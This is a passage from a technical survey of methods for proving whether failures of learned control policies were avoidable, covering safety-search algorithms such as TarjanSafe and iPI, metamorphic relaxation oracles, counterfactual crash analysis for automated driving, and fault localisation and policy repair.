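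Suppose the truck is in cell 8 at speed 2 and its brakes can fail once more. If it brakes and the brakes work, it reaches cell 9 at speed 1 and can still stop in time, so the value is 0. If the brakes fail, it reaches cell 10 at speed 2 and cannot stop, so the value is 1. The maximum for braking is therefore 1. Holding and accelerating also lead to unsafe or failed states, so the minimum over the actions is 1 and the state is unsafe. One cell earlier, both outcomes of braking have the value 0, so the state is safe.

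The calculation must start with the value 0 everywhere except in the failed states. A parked truck that holds its speed stays where it is, so the update leaves its value unchanged. If that value started at 1, the truck would always count as unsafe. Jain and colleagues prove that the values converge to the right answer if they start from 0.

Value iteration applies this update to every state until the values stop changing, and it ran out of memory on the tasks tested. A practical method needs to avoid examining most of the states.

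### Searching forward with TarjanSafe

TarjanSafe, the algorithm that Jain and colleagues designed for this purpose, starts in the state in question and explores only as far as it has to:

1. If the state has failed or is already known to be unsafe, answer "unsafe". If it is known to be safe or is a goal state, where the run ends, answer "safe".
2. Otherwise pick an action and examine each of its possible outcomes in the same way. If an outcome leads back to a state that the search is still examining, treat it as harmless for now, because going round in a circle without failing is allowed.
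3. If any outcome is unsafe, drop the action and try the next one.
4. If no action is left, record the state as unsafe.
5. If an action survives, answer "safe", but record the state as safe only if this answer doesn't depend on an earlier state that the search is still examining.

Step 5 prevents circular reasoning. If the search treats state B as safe because B leads back to A, and A later turns out to be unsafe, the result for B was wrong. To track these dependencies, the algorithm uses Robert Tarjan's 1972 method for finding groups of states that can all reach one another. It records a safe result only at the state through which the search entered the group.

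With reliable brakes, suppose the search starts from position 4 at speed 3 and tries holding first, then braking, then accelerating. It holds twice and reaches cell 10 at speed 3, where all three actions fail, so it records that state as unsafe. It then goes back to cell 7 and brakes instead, which leads to cell 9. Holding fails there and again in cell 10, so it brakes both times and comes to rest in cell 10. Holding there leads back to the same state, which closes a cycle. After examining only six states that had not already failed, the search has proved that the failure was avoidable and found a safe alternative, which is to hold once and then brake.

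### A ring road that defeats the search

Schmalz and Jain showed in 2026 that TarjanSafe can take exponential time even on a task that contains no danger at all. Their example works like a ring road with two lanes. The truck's only action is to drive on, and at each of d sections the wind may put it in either lane. After the last section the lanes merge, and the road returns to the start:

start → {left 1, right 1} → {left 2, right 2} → … → {left d, right d} → merge → start

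Nothing can go wrong on this road, and every state is plainly safe. But every "safe" answer along the way depends on the starting state, which the search is still examining, so TarjanSafe can't record any of these answers. When it reaches the left lane of section 2 from the right lane of section 1, it has already been there from the left lane of section 1, but it has to start again. It ends up following every possible route round the ring:

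| Sections | States | Routes that TarjanSafe follows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 32 |
| 20 | 42 | about 1 million |
| 40 | 82 | about 1.1 trillion |

At a million routes per second, the last case would take almost 13 days.

### Propagating danger backward

The opposite approach starts from the failed states and works backward. An action is unsafe if at least one of its outcomes is unsafe, and a state is unsafe if all of its actions are. The algorithm, which Schmalz and Jain call Prop-U, first marks the failed states. It then finds the actions that may lead to a marked state, marks any state that has no other actions, and repeats these two steps until no new states are marked. Every unmarked state is safe.

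For the truck with reliable brakes, suppose the failed states are those past cell 10. The first round marks speeds 2 and 3 in cell 10 and speed 3 in cell 9, because from those states the truck passes cell 10 even if it brakes. The second round marks speed 3 in cell 8, because braking leads to cell 10 at speed 2. No other states with speeds from 0 to 3 are marked.

The method comes from game theory, in which one player, the attacker, tries to reach certain states and the other tries to prevent it. Here the environment is the attacker. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) describes an efficient way to do this kind of calculation, using counters and processing only the transitions that lead into the growing set. Each transition is processed at most once, so the total time is at most proportional to the number of transitions. On the ring road, the algorithm has nothing to propagate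 and finishes immediately.

Prop-U has to list every failed state before it can take its first step, and there can be too many to fit in memory. Suppose a task has 80 variables and the failure condition mentions only the truck's position. Prop-U then has to list each failing position with every combination of values for the other 79 variables. Schmalz and Jain also tried binary decision diagrams, which represent a large set of states compactly as a graph of yes-or-no tests. The failed states then fit in memory, but after a few steps of propagation the diagrams became too large as well.

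### Repairing a candidate policy with iPI

Schmalz and Jain designed iPI, short for improved policy iteration, to search forward without TarjanSafe's repetitions. It begins with the assumption that every state is safe unless it has failed, and corrects this assumption as it learns more:

1. Start a new pass from the state in question, with no states marked as visited.
2. In each new state, go through the actions in a fixed order and take the first one whose outcomes all look safe. Examine the outcomes in the same way, but provisionally accept any state already visited in this pass.
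3. If every action in a state may lead to a state known to be unsafe, record the state as unsafe for good.
4. Stop if the starting state is unsafe, or if the policy built in this way reaches no state known to be unsafe. Otherwise begin another pass.

Marking visited states ensures that a pass examines each state at most once. On a ring road with 40 sections, one pass over 82 states is enough.

One pass isn't always enough, because iPI may accept a state too early. Suppose a truck can drive from the depot to junction B or junction C. The only road from B may take it to C or off a cliff, and the only road from C leads to B. The search tries B first, goes on to C, and provisionally accepts C because it has already visited B. It then finds the cliff and records B as unsafe. Back at the depot, it tries C and accepts that route because it has already visited C and hasn't recorded it as unsafe.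 In the next pass, it finds that C leads to B, which is now recorded as unsafe, so it rejects C and then the depot.

Every unsuccessful pass proves at least one more state unsafe, so there can't be more passes than states. Let n be the number of states, m the number of available actions added up over all states, and b the largest number of outcomes that an action can have. The running times are as follows:

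| Algorithm | Best case if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| TarjanSafe | number of states that the smallest safe policy can reach | at least 2^m |
| Prop-U | number of failed states | b × m |
| iPI | number of states that the smallest safe policy can reach | b × m × n |

The entry 2^m comes from Schmalz and Jain, but their example supports a slightly weaker claim. A ring road with d sections has 2d + 2 actions and 2^d routes, so the number of routes grows roughly as 2^(m/2). This is still exponential, and the case for iPI doesn't depend on the difference.

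iPI's worst-case running time is polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the result doesn't contradict the hardness of planning. iPI is fast on a large task only if it can reach an answer without visiting most of the states.

### Test results

Jain and colleagues compared TarjanSafe with LAO* and LRTDP, two established algorithms that apply the min-max update only to states they reach during a search. They ran each algorithm on up to 1,000 states from the failing runs on each benchmark task, with a limit of 30 minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory per state. All three decided almost every state within a fraction of a second. TarjanSafe was fastest overall because it often found a harmless cycle after only a few steps. Allowing the alternative only one or two departures from the tested policy made bugs harder to confirm, since such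 departures could not be part of a cycle.

Schmalz and Jain repeated the test with larger versions of most of these tasks and a 15-minute limit. Across all domains, iPI and TarjanSafe performed about equally well, and iPI solved almost all problems within a second. They also varied the order in which iPI tries actions. In these tasks, almost any order led quickly to a safe policy. Starting with the learned policy's own choices was no better than using the order in the model, and sorting the actions took extra time.

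A task based on the game *Flappy Bird* tests whether TarjanSafe's exponential worst case matters outside a constructed example. A bird moves up or down between fixed obstacles, and each move may or may not also carry it to the right. When it reaches the right-hand edge it returns to the left, so a safe policy keeps it flying in circles forever. As on the ring road, the bird can take many routes through the same states. On the safe states of this task, iPI's advantage over TarjanSafe grew exponentially. On the unsafe states there was no significant difference, because both algorithms could prove the starting state unsafe long before they had followed every route.

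iPI is therefore the better default, as it gives up little on easy tasks and avoids TarjanSafe's worst case. Schmalz and Jain call it the current best algorithm for deciding safety in their framework, but they tested it only against TarjanSafe. A strong competitor is PR2, a general planner for non-deterministic tasks. Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2023), in *PRP Rebooted*, report that it outperformed the four leading planners of its kind in 17 of 18 domains.

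PR2 looks for policies that reach a goal, but Schmalz and Jain show how to turn a safety problem into a goal-reaching one. They add an artificial goal as a possible outcome of every action in a state that has not failed, and make each failed state impossible to leave. Under the fairness assumption, a policy that never fails must eventually reach the artificial goal, while a policy that may fail can get stuck in a failed state. They did not run PR2 because this would have required translating the benchmarks into another modelling language.

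### Proving that no policy is safe

To prove a state safe, a search needs only one good action in each state it reaches, and a single cycle can end the proof. To prove it unsafe, the search has to refute every action, and then every action in a bad outcome of each of those. Suppose a truck with reliable brakes is travelling at speed 20, from which it needs 190 cells to stop. If it has exactly 190 cells left, a search that tries braking first finishes after 21 states. If it has 189 cells left, no policy can save it, but the search has to establish this for every mixture of braking, holding and accelerating. (A person who knows the formula for the stopping distance sees the answer at once, but the search doesn't have that formula.)

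A tester who only wants to confirm bugs can give up on such a state after a time limit, at the risk of missing a bug. But to show which decision made a failure unavoidable, the tester has to prove that the state after that decision is unsafe. Jain and colleagues call this the main new difficulty in analysing faults. LRTDP was slightly better than TarjanSafe on the hardest of these proofs, although it was slower on most others.

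Most proofs of this kind were still quick in the benchmarks, because the algorithms didn't have to search far ahead to find that every action led to failure. The proofs take longest when failure is certain but still many steps away. In *Flappy Bird*, unusually, safe states were harder for TarjanSafe than unsafe ones.

Tasks with nowhere safe to stop are also difficult. Only one of Cascioli and colleagues' benchmark domains has no safe policy. In it, a truck on an icy one-way line is safe only if it reaches its goal, but it may slip past packages it has to pick up. Analyzing failing runs took four minutes on a small version and ran out of memory on a larger one, on a computer with 64 gigabytes. When the truck could also park, analyzing the larger version took 59 minutes.

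### Large and continuous state spaces

The time these searches take depends less on the number of states than on the distance to the nearest harmless cycle or unavoidable failure. Schmalz and Jain's largest tasks have far more states than any computer could list, but the search can stop as soon as it reaches a state where the truck is parked, because a parked truck is safe whatever the other variables are. The number of possible outcomes per action also matters more than the number of states, because the alternative policy has to handle every outcome.

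Continuous states remove some of these advantages. A pendulum whose angle is a real number may return to almost the same position many times without repeating a state exactly, so the search may never find a cycle. The search can still succeed if the system comes to rest or reaches a goal state. Backward propagation cannot start by listing the failed states, because there are infinitely many of them. Rounding the angle to a grid would restore finite sets and cycles, but the proof would then apply only to the rounded model, and the real pendulum could deviate from that model.

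Cascioli and colleagues note that their analysis may never terminate when there are infinitely many states. It did terminate on three control tasks, each of which had a safe policy and few actions to choose from. It took one minute for a bouncing ball, two minutes for a car following another, and 54 minutes for an inverted pendulum. Verifying the final policies ran out of memory on all three. These tasks have only a few variables and deterministic dynamics, so the results give little reason to expect similar performance on a robot arm with many joints or a car among other drivers.

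## Proving a failure avoidable with only a simulator

iPI and the other searches for a safe alternative need a model that lists every possible outcome of an action. Many simulators don't provide one. They accept a state and an action and return a single next state. With such a simulator, a tester can still prove some failures avoidable, either by comparing the policy's behaviour in two related situations or by running the failure again with a different policy in control.

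### Removing an obstacle

Suppose a truck drives along a two-lane road. It moves one cell per step and can change lanes as it moves. It starts in the right lane at cell 1. One car is parked in the right lane at cell 4 and another in the left lane at cell 6. The policy under test steers left before cell 4 and back right before cell 6, passing both cars. The tester then removes the car in the left lane and runs the policy again from the same start. This time the truck stays in the right lane and hits the car at cell 4.

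The truck could have avoided the crash by repeating its actions from the first run. Parked cars don't affect how it moves, so it would have gone through the same cells and passed the one remaining car safely, as it did in the first run. To show this, the tester needs only the two runs, not a plan or a formula for the truck's motion.

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) turned this argument into a test oracle. The second situation is a relaxation of the first, altered in a way that can only make it easier. The idea comes from metamorphic testing, which software testers use when nobody knows a program's correct output. They run the program on related inputs and check whether the outputs are consistent with each other. *Gimitest* (2026) presents a general tool for testing policies trained by reinforcement learning. The tool includes this technique, though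 the paper points out that passing such checks is necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

Earlier metamorphic tests of driving systems compared single decisions using rules such as "slow down by 25% in rain", so the tester had to know the right rule first. A relaxation requires less knowledge, such as knowing that less traffic is easier to avoid than more.

### Why the argument works

Call the harder situation s and the easier one t. In a deterministic environment with a failure formula, the proof has four steps:

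1. The tested policy avoids the failure from s.
2. Some policy can therefore avoid it from s, so V*(s) = 1.
3. Because t is a relaxation of s, some policy can also avoid it from t, so V*(t) = 1.
4. The tested policy fails from t, so its value there is 0 and t is a bug state.

The policy's own success in the harder situation supplies the pessimistic bound that would otherwise have to come from a planner.

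With random outcomes, the same argument applies to probabilities. Let P(π, s) be the probability that the tested policy π fails from s, and P*(s) the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If the tested policy fails more often from t than from s, then

P*(t) ≤ P*(s) ≤ P(π, s) < P(π, t).

The first inequality holds because t is a relaxation, the second because no policy beats the best one, and the third because the tester measured it. So the tested policy does worse from t than another policy would.

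The proof depends on t being a relaxation of s. Eniser and colleagues require that for every policy in s, some policy in t succeeds at least whenever the first one does, under the same random events. Removing a parked car meets this condition, but removing a moving one may not. If a slow lorry is holding up the cars behind it, removing it could let them reach a junction just as the truck crosses. A crash there would not show that the policy had made a mistake.

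Eniser and colleagues consider only failures that can be detected from a single state, and leave temporal formulas to future work. For a safety formula, a tester could compare product states, which include the monitor's state. For example, changing the warning monitor from "one step left" to "clear" and nothing else is a relaxation, because it removes a deadline without adding one.

The change should also be small. If t is much easier than s, a decent policy will rarely fail on t. If the tester instead starts from a failure and looks for a harder variant that the policy passes, a large change makes a pass unlikely. Eniser and colleagues therefore apply only one modification at a time.

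### The π-fuzz experiments

Their framework, π-fuzz, first builds a pool of test states by random walks. It adds a state only if it is far enough from those already in the pool. When the policy fails from a pool state, the basic oracle tries up to 500 harder variants and reports a bug if the policy passes one of them. They tested neural networks in three games, with eight test runs of 24 hours each:

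| Game | Task | Easier variant | Harder variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Drive to the end of a two-lane road without a crash | Remove a car ahead | Add a car at a safe distance |
| LunarLander | Land a spacecraft on its legs | Lower the ground | Raise the ground |
| BipedalWalker | Walk across rough terrain without falling | Smooth the terrain | Roughen the terrain |

Highway was simple enough to compute the right answers for comparison. On average, the basic oracle confirmed 71.2 of the 79.8 avoidable failures that a perfect oracle found per test run. An oracle based on the rule "don't change your decision when the situation gets easier" found 40.3. It misses failures in which the policy takes the same first action in both situations and makes its mistake later.

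In LunarLander, a search from the states where the policy failed showed that at least half of the failures were unavoidable, so a tester who reported every failure as a bug would have been wrong at least half the time. The basic oracle confirmed 59.1 avoidable failures in LunarLander and 13.3 in BipedalWalker.

An extended version of the oracle also uses the states that the policy passes. It creates up to 500 easier variants of each state and reports every variant in which the policy fails. It found many more bugs in all three games, although variants of one state may well fail for the same reason.

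The number of confirmed failures also depended on the choice of test states. Purely random actions often put the lander in a position it could not recover from. Sampling actions from the tested network's output probabilities in some of the walks instead raised the number of confirmed failures in LunarLander from 22.5 to 59.1. Dropping the minimum distance between test states raised it further to 336.2, but these failures were more alike.

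The proof is strongest in Highway, where the other cars never change lanes or speed, so the agent can repeat its actions when there is one car fewer. In LunarLander, a spacecraft that repeats its actions over lower ground is still in the air at the end and has to descend further. The extra height plausibly helps, but Eniser and colleagues don't prove that it does. Smoother terrain in BipedalWalker plausibly helps too, but they don't prove this either. BipedalWalker is at least deterministic, so the argument requires only that the robot can cross the smoother terrain somehow, even if its actions have to be very different.

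### What random outcomes change

The counts above come from runs with a fixed random seed, a number that determines all the random events in a simulation. Fixing the seed makes each comparison fast, because one run per state is enough. But a failure confirmed this way is avoidable only in hindsight, because the other policy has to succeed under just that one seed.

Eniser and colleagues call such a failure a seed-bug and treat it as a practical substitute for a bug in the full sense. To test this, they ran the policy 50 times from each of the two states. The policy failed more often from the easier state for 98% of the seed-bugs in LunarLander and for most of those in Highway.

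Testing with a single seed also misses bugs, because a policy that fails too often from some state may happen to succeed under that seed. When the oracle compared failure rates instead, the average number of confirmed bugs in Highway rose to 553.2, against 588.7 for the perfect oracle.

However, this version can report a bug by chance alone. Suppose a policy is as good as possible and fails 10% of the time from a state and from each of its harder variants. If it fails in 5 of 50 runs from the original state, each variant has a 43% chance of showing fewer failures in 50 independent runs. With up to 500 variants to try, a false alarm is almost certain. Eniser and colleagues leave confidence bounds to future work. Without them, a tester should repeat any comparison that reports a bug, using new runs and preferably more of them.

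### Relaxations from simulation relations

Designing relaxations by hand is easy for obstacles but harder for a warehouse or a logistics network. In 2023, Eisenhut and colleagues automated the design of relaxations for deterministic planning tasks. Their method doesn't have to solve the planning problem, but it needs a planning model, so a simulator alone is not enough.

The method starts from simulation relations, which computer scientists use to compare systems. (The term is unrelated to simulators.) State t simulates state s if every action possible in s is also possible in t, and the state it leads to from t simulates the state it leads to from s. For example, a van with six litres of fuel simulates the same van with five, because it can make every trip the other can and always has a litre more afterwards.

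Eisenhut and colleagues use a numerical version called a dominance function. D(s, t) is a guaranteed minimum for how much cheaper the best plan from t is than the best plan from s. It can be negative, which means that t may be more expensive, but only up to a limit. If the policy's plan costs c(s) from s and c(t) from t, then t is a bug state whenever

c(t) > c(s) − D(s, t).

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the best cost from t. Suppose t is the same as s except that a road is closed, and the detour adds at most 2 to the cost, so D(s, t) = −2. If the policy's cost is 10 from s and 15 from t, some plan from t costs at most 12, so t is a bug state. A plain relaxation could not have used this pair, because s is the easier state.

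The method computes the function by splitting the task's variables into small groups, analysing each group separately and adding the results. It does this once per task, and comparing two states then takes little time.

Eisenhut and colleagues built two oracles on this basis. The variant oracle changes one variable of a test state at a time and runs the policy from up to ten of the resulting states. The shared-bounds oracle stores the best known cost for every state it has seen and uses each new result to improve the bounds of related states. This oracle can also run a short search from each test state. The table shows the percentage of test states that each oracle confirmed as bugs. "Search only" combines a planner with Aras, the plan-improvement tool.

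| Domain | Variants | Shared bounds | Shared bounds, short search | Search only | Shared bounds and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Satellite | 42.7 | 52.7 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 58.1 |
| Transport | 25.0 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 35.3 | 35.4 |
| Storage | 10.8 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| Matching Blocksworld | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Floortile | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

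The variant oracle is the most similar to π-fuzz. It mostly did poorly, partly because the tested networks were slow and it could make only ten comparisons per state instead of 500. Sharing bounds reuses runs the tester has already done. Its main advantage over search was speed. In Transport, a search-based oracle took more than half an hour to overtake it.

### Failures that comparison cannot reveal

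If a policy is equally bad in all related situations, the tester finds no difference between them. For the truck that must not pass cell 10, a natural relaxation is to start farther from the limit or at a lower speed. The tested policy holds its speed until cell 10 and fails from every start at speed 2 or 3. Any harder start is at least as fast, so the policy fails there too, and the oracle finds none of the 18 bug states.

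A sharper relaxation would find all 18 bug states. It would count one start as easier than another if full braking stops the truck in an earlier cell. The tested policy succeeds from cell 10 at speed 1, where full braking stops the truck in cell 10. Full braking from any of the bug states stops the truck in cell 10 or earlier, so these starts are at least as easy and the failures there were avoidable. But a tester who knows the stopping distance well enough to define this relaxation could have identified the safe states directly.

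Eisenhut and colleagues point out the same limit in their method. If all the bounds come from runs of the policy, the oracle can only find bugs that show up as differences between those runs. Adding bounds from a search removes this limit, which helps explain why the combined oracle did best in most domains.

Other metamorphic tests can detect failures that a formula about the final state misses. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) studies robots whose networks turn images and written instructions into movements. Metamorphic tests revealed more kinds of failure than goal checks did, especially in how the robots moved and handled objects, though goal checks remained effective at finding unfinished tasks. However, a difference in behaviour between two tests doesn't prove that a better policy would have avoided the failure unless the change between the tests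 is also a relaxation.

### Running the crash again with a changed driver

Researchers who study automated driving more often replace the policy than the situation. They return the simulation to a point before the crash and let a different policy take over. If the new policy avoids the crash, the failure was avoidable in that scenario, and the researchers don't have to prove that one situation is easier than another. Sievers and colleagues used older versions of a policy as alternatives, which suit this purpose because running them requires only a simulator.

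*Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) defines a collision as avoidable if the same system could have prevented it with different settings. The settings were the weights in an industry partner's path planner, which determine how strongly it penalises hard acceleration or dangerous situations. The paper's sequential method, based on industrial practice, first searches for a collision and then for settings that avoid it. Its combined method searches for both at once.

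The combined method found more avoidable collisions, including in cases where the sequential method found none. This is because the sequential method first searches for collisions alone, and that search may return one so severe that no settings can prevent it. The same thing can happen with the truck. Among starts at speed 3, the tested policy's lowest robustness is −5, from cells 0, 3, 6 and 9. If the first search returns cell 9, the second can't succeed, because no remedy exists from there. A combined search would reject cell 9 and continue until it found cell 0, 3 or 6, from which earlier braking avoids the failure.

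The reconfigured planner has no information about the future, since it receives the same inputs as before. The search, however, fits the settings to one scenario. A setting that always favours the right lane would count as a remedy for any crash at a barrier in the left lane, and the tester would still have to check whether it causes crashes elsewhere. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, that a crash may come from faulty perception or planning logic, which no choice of weights can repair, and the method would then classify the crash as unavoidable.

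Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) address part of this problem with a second test in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*. After a collision at an intersection, they rewind the simulation by two seconds, a figure from research on human reaction times. They then try 100 combinations of three planner parameters, which control braking and the angle within which the planner accounts for other cars. If none avoids the collision, they replace the planner with a learned safe policy. At each step, this policy evaluates 30 random actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk of a later collision.

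The other cars also had learned policies, either 50 that drove much alike or 50 that drove in varied ways. The table shows the results of 15,000 simulations per row:

| Scene | Other cars | Collisions | Avoided with new parameters | Avoided only by the safe policy | Not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across the road | alike | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns across the road | varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
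| Car crosses from the side | alike | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses from the side | varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

The safe policy chooses its actions from the current state, without advance knowledge of the other cars' movements. Those cars also react to it, because the simulator reruns their policies instead of replaying a recording. Its successes are therefore stronger evidence that a crash was avoidable than an escape route found with the other cars' movements fixed. The parameter search, like that of Calò and colleagues, still selects its remedy after the crash.

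Nishiyama and colleagues label the collisions in the last column unavoidable. That is too strong, because neither test is exhaustive and neither can detect a mistake made more than two seconds before the collision. On the truck's run from cell 4 at speed 3, for example, rewinding one step from the failure leads to cell 10, where no action can prevent the failure, but rewinding two steps leads to cell 7, where full braking still can.

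One avoidable collision happened because the planner's field of attention was too narrow. When the car ahead stopped in the middle of a turn, the planner braked, but it accelerated again after the car left that field and hit it. Widening the field's angle should prevent this crash but might make the planner react badly to traffic elsewhere.

### Escape routes that use the future

Ghodsi and colleagues from NVIDIA and New York University estimated that over 90% of their simulated accidents were still avoidable about two seconds before the collision. They assumed a driver who knows the path of every other car in advance.

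An escape path also has to keep the car on the road and out of a collision only until one time step, or half a second, after the original crash, so a path that leads to another crash a second later would count. Because an attacking car may stop abruptly when it hits its target, the method assumes that without the crash the attacker would have continued at the same speed.

The attackers also affect whether these accidents are a fair test. They caused 107 accidents in 210 simulations with the highest limits on steering and acceleration, but only 26 with the same steering limit and one-eighth of the acceleration. The 90% figure applies to this mixture of attacks and could be different in normal traffic.

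Ghodsi and colleagues also measured how hard each accident was to avoid, by counting the safe paths and estimating how much steering and acceleration they required. The 17 hardest cases had extremely few safe paths, and all of them took considerable effort. In one example, two cars attacked from behind, and the tested car had to change lanes almost immediately. We learn less about the policy from a crash like that than from one it could easily have avoided in many ways.

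*A2CoST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reverses the order by planning an escape before it looks for a crash. It describes a straight one-way motorway in a logic programming language, with rules for accelerating, braking and changing lanes. A logic solver then generates manoeuvres for all the cars, including one that must overtake the others without a collision. The rest of the procedure uses a simulator:

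1. Put the policy under test in control of the overtaking car.
2. Adjust the timing and strength of the other cars' manoeuvres until the tested car crashes.
3. Keep the other cars' behaviour fixed and give the overtaking car back its planned manoeuvres.
4. Vary the details of those manoeuvres until the car gets through without a collision.

This is also a sequential search, but it avoids much of the problem that Calò and colleagues found, because every scenario starts with a known way out. Step 2 may still change the traffic so much that the planned escape no longer works, so the method does not guarantee that a collision is avoidable. It found avoidable collisions in scenarios with up to five other cars, and also found them for a neural network that drives from camera images. Its scenarios had accelerations much closer to those recorded on a real motorway than scenarios from reinforcement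 learning or random search did.

The driver in the remedy again knows in advance what the traffic will do, because the solver plans all the manoeuvres together and step 4 can try one set of details after another against the same traffic. Wang and colleagues say that they don't determine who is responsible for a collision. Their method also doesn't yet handle city streets.

### A careful driver without foreknowledge

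Tran and colleagues replace the ideal driver with a fixed model of a careful human, taken from a safety standard of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. They apply it to situations where an oncoming car either makes a U-turn or swerves around an obstacle into the tested car's lane. The modelled driver never steers, and it does nothing until the other car enters the driver's side of the road (for a U-turn) or the driver's lane (for a swerve). It then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to apply the brakes, and the deceleration takes another 0.6 seconds to reach 7.6 metres per second squared.

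If the careful driver avoids a collision, the tested system should have avoided it too. For example, suppose the tested car travels at 20 km/h in the second lane from the centre, and an oncoming car at 10 km/h starts a U-turn. The careful driver crashes if the cars are 15 metres apart when the turn starts, but not if they are 16 metres apart. Tran and colleagues chose tests just inside this boundary.

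Of the three ways of handling the future, this is the most useful for judging a policy, because the careful driver reacts only to what has already happened. The benchmark assumes that this driver notices danger immediately and perfectly, so it tests a policy's perception as well as its decisions. It can show that a crash was avoidable but not that it was unavoidable, since steering may prevent a crash that braking can't.

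Tran and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system in commercial use, and six neural networks that turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. Of 426 runs, 176 ended in a collision that the careful driver would have avoided. In each scenario, at least one of the tested systems did not crash, which supports classifying the collisions as avoidable. When an oncoming car swerved, the network LAV avoided a collision in all 18 runs, while the other five networks crashed in 89 of their 90 runs.

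Autoware's recordings suggest why it failed. In one U-turn, Autoware detected the oncoming car but predicted that the car would drive diagonally across the road and off it. Autoware corrected this prediction only 0.7 seconds before impact. The researchers then added a simple safety mechanism that brakes hard whenever the estimated time to collision falls below two seconds. In the swerve tests, this reduced Autoware's collisions from 44 to 3 in 72 runs.

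## Finding the faulty decision and repairing it

Once a tester knows that a failure was avoidable, the next step is to find the decision that caused it. Steinmetz and colleagues left this problem to future work. Jain and colleagues solve it for safety by defining a fault as a decision that the policy makes in a safe state and that can lead to an unsafe one. A state is safe if some policy can guarantee to avoid failure from it, and unsafe otherwise.

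With reliable brakes, the truck's state is safe exactly when p + v(v − 1)/2 is at most 10. On the run from position 4 at speed 3, the sum changes as follows:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and speed | (4, 3) | (7, 3) | (10, 3) | (12, 2) |
| p + v(v − 1)/2 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Status | safe | safe | unsafe | failed |
| Action | hold | hold | brake | brake |

The fault is the decision to hold speed at (7, 3).

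### Searching the run backwards

A tester usually has no formula for the safe states, so has to apply a search such as TarjanSafe or iPI to each state of the run. Jain and colleagues work backwards from the end of the run, storing every result for use on earlier states. On the truck's run, the search records (10, 3) as unsafe and can then immediately reject holding at (7, 3), because holding leads to (10, 3). It then finds that braking at (7, 3) is safe, so the decision to hold there was the fault.

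In a deterministic environment, a run that starts in a safe state and ends in failure has exactly one fault, because every action in an unsafe state leads to another unsafe state. The tester can therefore stop searching after finding that fault.

When decisions have non-deterministic outcomes, a run can return to safety by luck and contain several faults. For example, if a truck's brakes may fail every time they are used, the truck is safe only while parked. If it sets off, happens to stop in time and then sets off again, the run contains two faults. The tester also has to check outcomes that did not occur on this run, because a decision is a fault if even one of its possible outcomes is unsafe.

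*VESPA* (2026), a method for adapting policies after a failed safety proof, instead goes back a chosen number of steps from the violation. This is simpler, but the right number varies. At speed 3, the truck's fault comes two steps before it passes the limit. At speed 20 with exactly 190 cells left, the truck can still stop, but if it keeps that speed, it passes the limit ten steps later. Going back only five steps would then lead to a state from which no policy could stop the truck in time.

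Jain and colleagues tested the backward search on the failing runs from their fuzzer. With TarjanSafe, the search found at least one fault in 86% of the runs, and almost always exactly one. They don't break down the other 14%, which may include runs that contain no fault because they never enter a safe state, and runs where the search missed a fault because it ran out of time or memory. TarjanSafe was consistently faster on whole runs than the two established algorithms, LRTDP and LAO*.

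### How many decisions have to change

A run with one fault may still need more than one change. If the truck brakes at (7, 3), it reaches (9, 2), where the tested policy would hold its speed and pass the limit, so the truck has to brake there too. The tested policy brakes by itself only in cell 10.

Jain and colleagues measure this by limiting how often the alternative policy may depart from the tested one. With a limit of r, it may choose a different action at most r times on any run. To decide whether such an alternative exists, they give each departure a cost of 1 and each failed state a cost of r + 1. The cost of any other state is 0 if the run has reached a goal there, and otherwise

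J(s) = min over actions a of ( c(s, a) + max over possible outcomes s′ of a: J(s′) ),

where c(s, a) is 1 if a differs from the tested policy's choice and 0 if it doesn't. If several functions satisfy this equation, J is the smallest. An alternative within the limit exists exactly when J(s) ≤ r.

From (4, 3), the smallest sufficient limit is 2 changes, because no single change works. For example, if the truck brakes only at (4, 3), it passes through cells 6, 8 and 10 and reaches cell 11.

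The smallest sufficient limit indicates how small a repair could be. Jain and colleagues suggest that experts could use it to judge how severe a bug is, since a failure that one changed decision prevents may be easier to repair than one that requires five. However, the limit applies to each run separately, and when outcomes are non-deterministic, different runs may need changes in different states. The complete repair can therefore be larger than the limit. Jain and colleagues also tried counting changes over the whole policy, but this took a lot of computation.

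Counting departures from the policy overstates the size of a repair whenever the safe alternative repeats a changed decision in a cycle. Suppose a policy always accelerates from rest, and the truck is parked in cell 10, where the only safe alternative is to stay forever. That alternative departs from the policy at every step, so no finite limit on departures is high enough to catch the bug, even though a developer would only have to change the policy's action in one state.

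Limiting the search to one or two changed decisions made individual bugs harder to confirm, but it was more useful for analysing whole runs, where the search also has to prove states unsafe. The limited search has far fewer alternatives to rule out, so it was often fast where the unlimited search was slow. It also more often found several faults in the same run. But these faults show only that one or two changes after the faulty decision are no longer enough to avoid the failure. A policy that changed more decisions might still avoid it.

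### Repairing the policy's scores

Cascioli and colleagues use faults to repair policies automatically. Their policies are tree ensembles, made up of many small decision trees. In each tree, a series of tests such as "is the speed above 1?" leads to a leaf, which holds a score for each action. The policy adds up the trees' scores and takes the action with the highest total. Cascioli and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 trees to imitate the neural networks that Jain and colleagues had tested.

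The repair loop has four steps:

1. Fuzz the policy from a set of starting states to find failing runs.
2. Find the faults on these runs.
3. Change the policy so that it no longer takes the faulty action in any faulty state found so far.
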